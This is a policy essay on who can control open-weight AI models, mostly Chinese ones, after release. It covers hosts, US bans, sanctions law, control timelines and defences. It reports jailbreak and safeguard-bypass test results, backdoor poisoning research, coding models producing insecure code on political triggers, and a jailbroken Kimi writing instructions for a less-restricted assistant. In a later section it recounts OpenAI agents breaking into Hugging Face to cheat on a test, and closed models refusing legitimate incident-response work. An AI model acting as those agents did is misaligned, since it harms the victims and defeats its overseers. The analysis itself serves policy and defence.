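A developer with no customers or money in the EU can more easily ignore a fine from the European Commission. Companies in China now make many of the most popular open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

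A government that can't give orders to the developer has to deal with whoever runs the model for people in its country. That may be the developer offering its own app, a domestic host that has downloaded the weights, or users running the model on their own computers.

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, the Italian data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's app to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order covered only the data that these companies handled. R1's weights were already on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, so an Italian company could still download them and run the model in Milan without sending any data to DeepSeek.

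### What a domestic host can change

A host in the user's own country can keep requests on its own servers, so they don't go to China. The host can also add filters, ban accounts and keep logs, and local courts can order it to hand over records or stop offering the model. In STAMP's terms, that country's government still has no control action that works on the developer, but it can act on the host.

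A company can host R1 with no involvement from DeepSeek, because the MIT licence doesn't require any contact with the developer. Moonshot may be more involved with hosts of Kimi K3, because its talks with the large American cloud companies included access to data.

A host can also train the model further. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided or answered with the Chinese government's positions. Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 censored topics, then collected some 40,000 prompts about them for the training. This changed R1's behaviour on the topics Perplexity had identified, but a host can't use this method to correct behaviour it hasn't noticed.

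Some of these models' behaviors are hard to notice. The Manhattan Institute describes a 2025 test in which the security company CrowdStrike added unrelated mentions of subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs to programming tasks. DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a similar effect when its testers described the user as a US government employee. Three in four of the Chinese coding models then produced less secure code, and the vulnerability score of one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130%.

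These results could come from sabotage or from an accident of training. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it acts elsewhere, and training a model to follow China's content rules might also have side effects. A host can't easily tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't have the training data. Anthropic and AISI found that as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. The Manhattan Institute notes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence work, but that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model.

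Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, replies that any AI system may have security flaws that are hard to detect, wherever it was made. That is true of the weights, which are just as hard to interpret when the developer is American. But an American court can order an American developer to produce its training records, while it has little power over a company with no presence in the United States.

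Companies can still limit what a backdoor or other hidden flaw could do, even if they don't know whether one exists. Uren reports that the delivery company DoorDash, which uses several Chinese models, treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including any action a model proposes. DoorDash also checks the files' hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards.

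### What government tests have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST and the US government's main tester of AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely, on average, to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

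CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. They did this in English and when run from downloaded weights, so moving the model to an American server doesn't remove the problem. A host can do more about jailbreaks, because it can put its own filters around the model.

The Manhattan Institute suggests that China may have deliberately made its open-weight models easy to jailbreak. It points out that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights can't be the cause. But the comparison doesn't show intent, because DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training.

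CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results of two cyber tests. ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The most severe outcome lets the attacker run any code on the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

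| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities on which the model reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model finished it in six or seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder to attack.

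The table probably overstates how useful the American models are to an attacker, because the institutes switched off the safeguards around them to measure their maximum capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. K3 helped with every kind of attack in the tests without its safeguards interfering.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched K3 as a service and four days before it published the weights. The UK and US governments knew roughly what K3 could do while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, but neither could force it to. The assessment's comparison with other models also went out of date quickly. In August Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which would put it well ahead of K3 if Z.ai ran the test the same way.

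CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any advanced Chinese AI system's release. It also argues for looking at what these systems can do, as well as how far they trail American ones. K3's results support this, since a model far behind the best can still break into a poorly defended company.

### The White House decision not to test open-weight models

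In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which developers would submit their most advanced models for government testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American media reports, says the order lets the government access certain models within the 30 days before release.

On 4 August, US officials told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to two people familiar with the discussions. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* cites these sources and lists Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI as attending the meeting. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that the exemption includes Chinese models. The administration had not published the testing framework and might never do so. Xinhua reports that an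 exempt model could still face review later if its capabilities improved sharply.

The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended a flexible approach on the same day. He said formal regulation would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

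The exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, since a later finding can't affect the copies people already have.

A practical counterargument, which applies only to foreign developers, is that Moonshot would have little reason to volunteer a model for American testing, and CAISI can test any published model without permission. Meta and Nvidia were present, and the government could have asked them to submit their open-weight models before release.

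### Keeping DeepSeek out of government systems

American agencies began restricting DeepSeek long before they agreed on a general policy. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* reports that the Pentagon's information systems agency was the first to block it, on 28 January 2025. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred DeepSeek from government devices, as did states including Texas and Virginia. The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports that members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025, which would keep Chinese AI out of all federal agencies.

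The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an existing law on supply-chain risks to order federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, although the public first saw it in October. The order doesn't cover national security systems, which come under other authorities, and agencies can apply for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) stresses that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

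Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists them: the company's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal details, and employees' prompts could reach the Chinese government. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this is good evidence against running R1 on an American server.

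The order nevertheless covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could include a domestic host's version of R1. CAISI's results would have justified this part of the order better than flaws in a phone app. A broad ban does save agencies from having to work out where each product sends its data.

Contractors need to know which products contain DeepSeek's work. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many civilian contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including into what their subcontractors supply, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. The order's wording leaves some cases unclear. R1 1776 seems to fall under it, although an American company changed the model. DeepSeek also made small distilled versions of R1 by training Meta's Llama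 models on R1's answers. A third company may have merged one of those into something else without recording it, and a contractor that doesn't recognise the result as a derivative can't report it.

Two House committees want to go further. They began investigating in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, according to House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In their November report, the two chairmen proposed banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Congress had not enacted any of this, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The investigators did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to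 a cyberattack or a leak. They also recommended an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would help contractors with the inquiry DHS already expects.

### Whether the US can block a download

Procurement rules work because the government is the customer. To stop private companies from using a Chinese model, the government would need a different power, and the obvious powers were designed for trade.

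The Commerce Department can block transactions in information technology with companies from countries it considers foreign adversaries, under rules known as ICTS. The Treasury can impose sanctions that forbid Americans from doing business with a company. Both powers rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in an emergency but exempts the exchange of information. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

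Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that the exemption might also protect open weights. According to Webster and Xu's summary of his reasoning, a company that downloads the weights signs nothing, pays nothing and receives no continuing service from the developer. A court could therefore treat the download as a transfer of information, like importing a book, rather than a transaction the government may prohibit. Harrell considers the question open. A court might instead decide that weights are more like a machine, since people use them to do work and can't read them. Henderson and Lemley's argument that weights are purely functional, which weakens developers' copyright claims, could help the government.

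Webster and Xu point out that Kimi K3's licence removes much of this doubt for large hosts. They must sign a contract with Moonshot before they can sell access, which lets Moonshot earn money from American hosts, but the Commerce Department could block that contract. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, carrying out the contract would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company.

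The government couldn't restrict R1 this way, because R1's hosts need no agreement with DeepSeek. Companies that run K3 internally don't need one with Moonshot either. If sanctions prevented a K3 host from signing an agreement with Moonshot, the host would have to stop selling K3 or breach the licence. Moonshot would find it difficult to sue in an American court while under sanctions. Large cloud companies would almost certainly stop selling K3, but a small host might risk the breach.

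A third tool is the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed foreign companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs in 2025, which a source said would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes export controls as a puzzling way to restrict something Americans import. A listing would probably work mostly by making companies nervous about any dealings with the lab.

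Axios also reports that the White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Liability would give hosts a reason to test a model, limit its access and monitor its use, all of which they can do. But no host can honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so requiring a strict guarantee would amount to a ban. CNAS makes a more achievable proposal, that the Commerce Department establish best practices for how cloud companies test models from developers they don't trust.

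| Tool | What officials had done by November 2026 | Effect on a US host | Effect on a private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device bans and procurement rules | Applied them to DeepSeek | Only in work for the government | Only on government systems and in contractors' work |
| Commerce's powers over technology transactions | Circulated draft rules in 2025, then dropped them | Strong for K3, doubtful for R1 | Doubtful |
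| Sanctions | Threatened them in July 2026 | Strong for K3, doubtful for R1 | Doubtful |
| Entity List | Considered it in 2025 and threatened it in July 2026 | Mostly indirect | Little or none |
| Security guarantee and liability for hosts | Considered it, then dropped it | Strong | None |

According to Axios, officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all the measures discussed in 2025, but some of those officials have since left. The release of K3 revived the debate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

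The threats came after the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Moonshot denies it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks the timing makes Fable an unlikely source. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3 and was unavailable for about half of that time. Even if the accusation is correct, sanctions would punish Moonshot for how it made the model and leave the downloaded copies as capable as before.

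### What China requires of its developers

The Chinese government has direct power over Moonshot and DeepSeek, which the American government lacks. According to Just Security, a company must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content rules before offering it to the public there. The screening mainly concerns the model's output, and its effects seem to remain in the weights. That would explain why CAISI found Communist Party narratives in downloaded copies and why Perplexity had censorship to remove.

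China's guidance on other risks is softer. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version refined how risks are classified and began grading them, so that more serious risks can be treated more strictly. The committee's advice to open-source developers isn't binding.

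The Chinese government may soon want more control over releases. Uren wrote in July that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Until then, openness had suited both the companies and the state. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's product director, said in 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models", and the government presented AI as a public good for all countries. Uren expects the government's attitude to change as the models become better at hacking, because a government concerned with order is unlikely to welcome powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

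An export restriction would be much more effective than an American ban at stopping the next model, because it would apply before the developer released the weights. Chinese companies could still sell access from their own servers. Webster and Xu note that Alibaba has already explored offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. American users would then have to send their data to a Chinese company or do without the model. But an export restriction couldn't recall R1 or K3, which would keep running on American machines without further updates from their developers.

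### Who would bear the cost of a ban

Supporters of restrictions worry about two dangers, and a ban would help with only one. The first is that a Chinese model may harm the people who rely on it, through a backdoor, bad code or slanted answers. Senator Cotton warns in a letter published by his office that defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding agent uses Kimi, and that audits give limited assurance against backdoors. Keeping such models out of weapons software would reduce this danger directly.

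The second danger is that someone will use a Chinese model to attack Americans. An American ban would do very little to prevent this, because the attacker could run the model in another country or ignore the law at home. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce for the same reason. A ban would also deprive law-abiding companies of a tool that attackers could still use.

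A ban could be expensive for those companies. Uren reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, and that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies, warning that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access to every model. Nearly half the founders in a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products.

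Defenders would also lose a useful tool. Hugging Face ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The model analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company.

Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. A source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies bring the administration a proposal to ban open models every three to five months. Companies defending open models include Nvidia, which sells the chips to run them, and startups that want cheap models. These financial interests are a reason to prefer measures based on test results over measures based on the developer's location, though they don't make either side wrong.

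A Just Security proposal would have the government test every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and admit only those that pass. This is fairer than a ban and would give hosts a clear rule. It would have less effect on open weights than the proposal implies, because people could still download a model that failed, or one that passed and later proved dangerous.

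Uren and the Manhattan Institute would rather give American companies a better alternative. The Manhattan Institute suggests protecting closed developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American hosts would then have a supplier that US courts and regulators can question about its training data, although the published weights would be no easier to recall than R1's.

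## What the control structure looks like below the developer after release

Each organisation that keeps some control over a published model can act on only some of the copies. An American court could order an American host to stop selling access to Kimi K3, but the order would not affect a copy in Singapore or on somebody's own machine.

While a model is closed, the developer runs the service, perhaps with a cloud partner, and a government may have power over both. Control actions can reach every user, and every user's requests provide feedback. Once the weights are published, the developer no longer connects the users. Hubs, hosts, companies with their own copies and private users each control only their own site or machines. Tse and colleagues write that each organisation along the chain needs its own internal rules, because the developer's controls "do not travel with the weights".

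These controllers share little information. Two hosts may ban the same person without either knowing that the other did. Others learn nothing about how a private copy is used unless the user tells them or somebody investigates a crime.

The copies still have the same flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few base models, one flaw can make many of those products fail together. Thousands of organisations may then each have to discover and fix the same problem separately.

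### A danger discovered a month after release

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, and 30 days later university researchers discover that a cheap fine-tune makes it very good at breaking into the software many water companies use to run their pumps. The developer's tests missed this. The table shows what happens at each level after the discovery, with rough, illustrative times.

| Level | How it learns of the danger | What it can do | Time needed after it learns |
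|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The researchers tell it | Take down its files, withdraw its own service, warn users, publish a corrected version | Hours to days, with no effect on existing copies |
| Hubs | The developer or a user reports the model | Remove the model and the copies they can recognise | About a day for each hub that agrees |
| Inference hosts | News, or a warning if the developer knows who they are | Add filters or withdraw the model | Hours, once each host decides to act |
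| Companies running their own copies | News | Restrict or replace the model | Days to months |
| Private users | News | Delete their copies, if they want to | No limit |
| Governments | Their own tests, or a report | Warn the public, and give orders to companies within their reach | Days to months |
| Maker of the pump software | The researchers tell it | Write and distribute a fix | Days to write, weeks for customers to install |

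Such a discovery could realistically take a month. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. If GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August, CAISI's assessment of it appeared 23 days later and Anthropic's 35 days later.

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. ASCII.jp's *「誰でも入手できるAI」がサイバー攻撃を自律構築 Anthropicが「GLM-5.3」に警鐘* adds that the model built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It also reports that Anthropic found versions with weaker safeguards, published by other people within days of the release, so these were probably in circulation before either Anthropic's or CAISI's assessment. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but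 CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

In the water example, no one has the job of collecting the reports and deciding for everybody that the model is too dangerous to use. Tse and colleagues leave the response to a late red-zone finding to the "ecosystem", without saying who should lead it.

Even when somebody could act, it is also unclear who has the authority to decide. A hub may remove the model but usually has no legal duty to, and it may want proof that the researchers are right. A host may think the decision belongs to the developer. The developer may reply that the researchers' fine-tune is dangerous, not its own model. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when people modify a model to do harm.

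Even warning people about a flaw is difficult. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team handles a new flaw. The team keeps the report private, prepares a fix, and then tells everyone to upgrade. The developer of an open-weight model can't easily do the same, because it has no list of the people who need a private warning, and attackers would also learn from a public warning what the model can do. Attackers won't install the corrected version either. The maker of the pump software is in a better position, because its customers want the fix.

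### The condition for control to work

Control prevents the harm only if the following holds, with every time counted from the day of release:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The action must also affect either the copy that will cause the harm or its target. Suppose an attacker downloads the model on day 2 and is ready to shut down pumps on day 60. The researchers discover the danger on day 30, the hubs spend three days deciding, and they remove the model on day 34. The removal comes 26 days before the attack but does not affect it, because the attacker already has a copy.

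The software maker could still succeed. If it also takes three days to decide and then seven to write a fix, the fix is ready on day 40. A water company that installs it within 14 days is safe from this attack by day 54, but one that takes 30 days is still exposed on day 60.

The companies hosting a closed model can withdraw it very quickly. Anthropic and AWS withdrew Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's order. But nobody except the person or organization holding a private copy of an open-weight model can withdraw that copy, however early others detect the danger.

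Defenders can gain time by starting work before a model's weights are released. CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights came out, which left little time for repairs. The lag between closed and open-weight models can give defenders much longer. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 140 days after the announcement. The defenders didn't have to wait for tests of GLM-5.3 before starting work, because they had already seen what Mythos Preview could do.

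### Defences that act on the harm

If nobody can reach an attacker's private copy of a model, the only people who still have some control are those in charge of the attacker's target or of something the attacker needs. They don't have to know which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

A software fix removes a flaw, but it also helps attackers find that flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A fix therefore briefly increases the danger for those who haven't installed it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected more attacks on known flaws that organisations had not yet fixed. As models shorten the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it, installing fixes quickly matters more.

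In biology, companies that make DNA to order can check each order before filling it. Typically, a program compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and staff follow up any match by asking who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Refusing an order can stop someone who has detailed instructions from a model but still needs the material. But a customer can go to a company that doesn't check, which is a good reason to make the checks compulsory, as in the example Tse and colleagues give. A program that looks for known sequences may also miss a dangerous new one, and someone who gets a virus from another source doesn't need to order its DNA.

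The two defences differ most in what happens if they fail. A software company may be able to release an emergency fix within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in a July 2026 statement on the company's website that capable models might let attackers quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines. The check on the DNA order may therefore be the last control that works in time against such an attack.

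Other harms have no equivalent of a fix or an order form. A person who makes a fake nude image at home needs nothing more from anyone, and the victim may learn of it only once it is online. Websites can remove the image and police can investigate, but only after at least some of the harm is done.

Open weights can strengthen such defences, but Tse and colleagues caution that the total danger falls only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

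### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model against an attack

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best-documented case of open weights helping a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the hub's processing system to run code there. The attackers collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the break-in. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

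To find out what the attackers had done, Hugging Face had to give a model large amounts of real attack code. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of this work, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand which credentials the attackers had touched and which of their actions were decoys, which can speed up decisions about what to repair. The model apparently didn't stop the attack. OpenAI, whose closed models had carried out the attack during a test, confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun analyzing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

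Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack. It adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on closed services. Developers of closed models could instead approve security teams in advance for a less restricted version, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. That would help companies that apply early, but a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply. The company would also have to send its stolen credentials and the attackers' code to someone else's servers, which Hugging Face avoided.

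### Where people want to place the duties

Shortly after the attack, a public argument began about restricting open-weight models. On 24 July, after reports that US officials might limit the use of Chinese ones, technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories and notes that OpenAI signed later than most. The companies accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure".

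The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This works well for ordinary harms, which lawmakers can study and correct, but badly for a catastrophic capability in a published model, because if the proof is the harm itself, it comes too late. A laboratory demonstration before release would avoid this problem, and the signatories support rigorous testing.

Amodei wrote three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, which he thought would do nothing to stop attackers. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation. Only the tests would apply directly to the decision to publish, and he didn't specify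 in his statement which result should stop a release.

Buytaert would divide the duties among everyone who controls a decision. The developer would be responsible for testing and release, and the distributor for checking a file's origin and integrity. The company that builds a product with the model would be responsible for what the model may access, and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and a bar can be liable for serving someone who is already drunk. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation similarly told Cybernews, in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, that a business is responsible for the security of the system it deploys.

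In the water example, this principle gives the hub, the host and the water company duties they can each perform. It offers little protection against the attacker, who has complete control of a private copy and will ignore the duties that come with it. Buytaert acknowledges that if a model makes catastrophic harm much easier, its release may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would therefore let a government block a release given clear evidence that publication would make such harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he expected one eventually would.

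### The argument over loss of control

People also disagree about the risk of AI systems escaping human control, as distinct from people misusing them. Barrett and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines this risk as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse than offering a closed service, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

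Some people who work on AI safety argue that there is no workable plan for loss of control in open models. Most research on the problem assumes that whoever runs an AI system wants to control it and will pay for monitoring. Someone who runs a downloaded model may do neither, and one careless operator could be enough to cause a loss of control. A common reply is that the most capable models will be inside the large companies, which will see the danger first and can use better-controlled models for defence. But for this to work, the companies would have to report what they saw, everyone would have to agree that it was a serious warning, and governments would have to respond within months, before open-weight models caught up.

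The July attack gives some support to Tse and colleagues, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed. OpenAI says they worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to a test and looked for a way in so that they could cheat. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent this, but it did allow OpenAI to contain its agents and pause their training. If a private user had started the same attack with a downloaded model and couldn't or wouldn't stop it, Hugging Face would have had to rely on its own defences, unless it could trace the machines and get someone to switch them off.

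There is less evidence from open models. After Mindgard got past the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, the model wrote instructions for a second assistant with even fewer limits. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale, quoted by CBS News, thinks such an agent could theoretically create a swarm of others that improve themselves. The experiment didn't demonstrate this, and Mindgard could end it at any time.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Publishing weights may not have increased the risk so far, and there may still be no plan if it does later. Early signs of trouble in private copies could also easily go unnoticed.

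### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

The largest factual dispute is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories of the industry letter expect it to, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The answer probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models to find flaws and can often repair them quickly. In biology, knowing about a danger sooner doesn't shorten a vaccine trial much. The pre-release tests Amodei proposes can measure what a model can do, but they can't show whether thousands of water companies will install a fix in time.

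It is also unclear whether blocking a release would achieve anything when similar models are available from other countries. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Amodei says even China would have to take part for tests to be effective, and he thinks it might cooperate to prevent biological weapons. Webster (2026) gives some reason in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* to think such cooperation is possible. In July, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability", and Webster believes the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

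Better evidence wouldn't settle how much danger is acceptable in return for wider access. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* puts more weight on innovation and liberty, and regards government restrictions as a greater risk at present than the models. Someone could accept Amodei's estimate of the danger from biology and still think that leaving the strongest models to a few companies or governments is worse.

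Commercial interests make it harder to tell which views people would hold without them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety are sincere, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Many signatories of the July letter, such as Nvidia, also have money at stake.

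People also disagree about who should prove their case when the evidence is incomplete. Buytaert would allow publication unless a government has clear evidence of catastrophic danger. Amodei would make the developer of a highly capable model test it first. If Buytaert's rule allows the release of a dangerous model, nobody can take back the published weights. If a mandatory test wrongly holds back a safe model, the developer can publish it later, but companies and researchers can't use it in the meantime, and a government that misuses the tests could delay it much longer.
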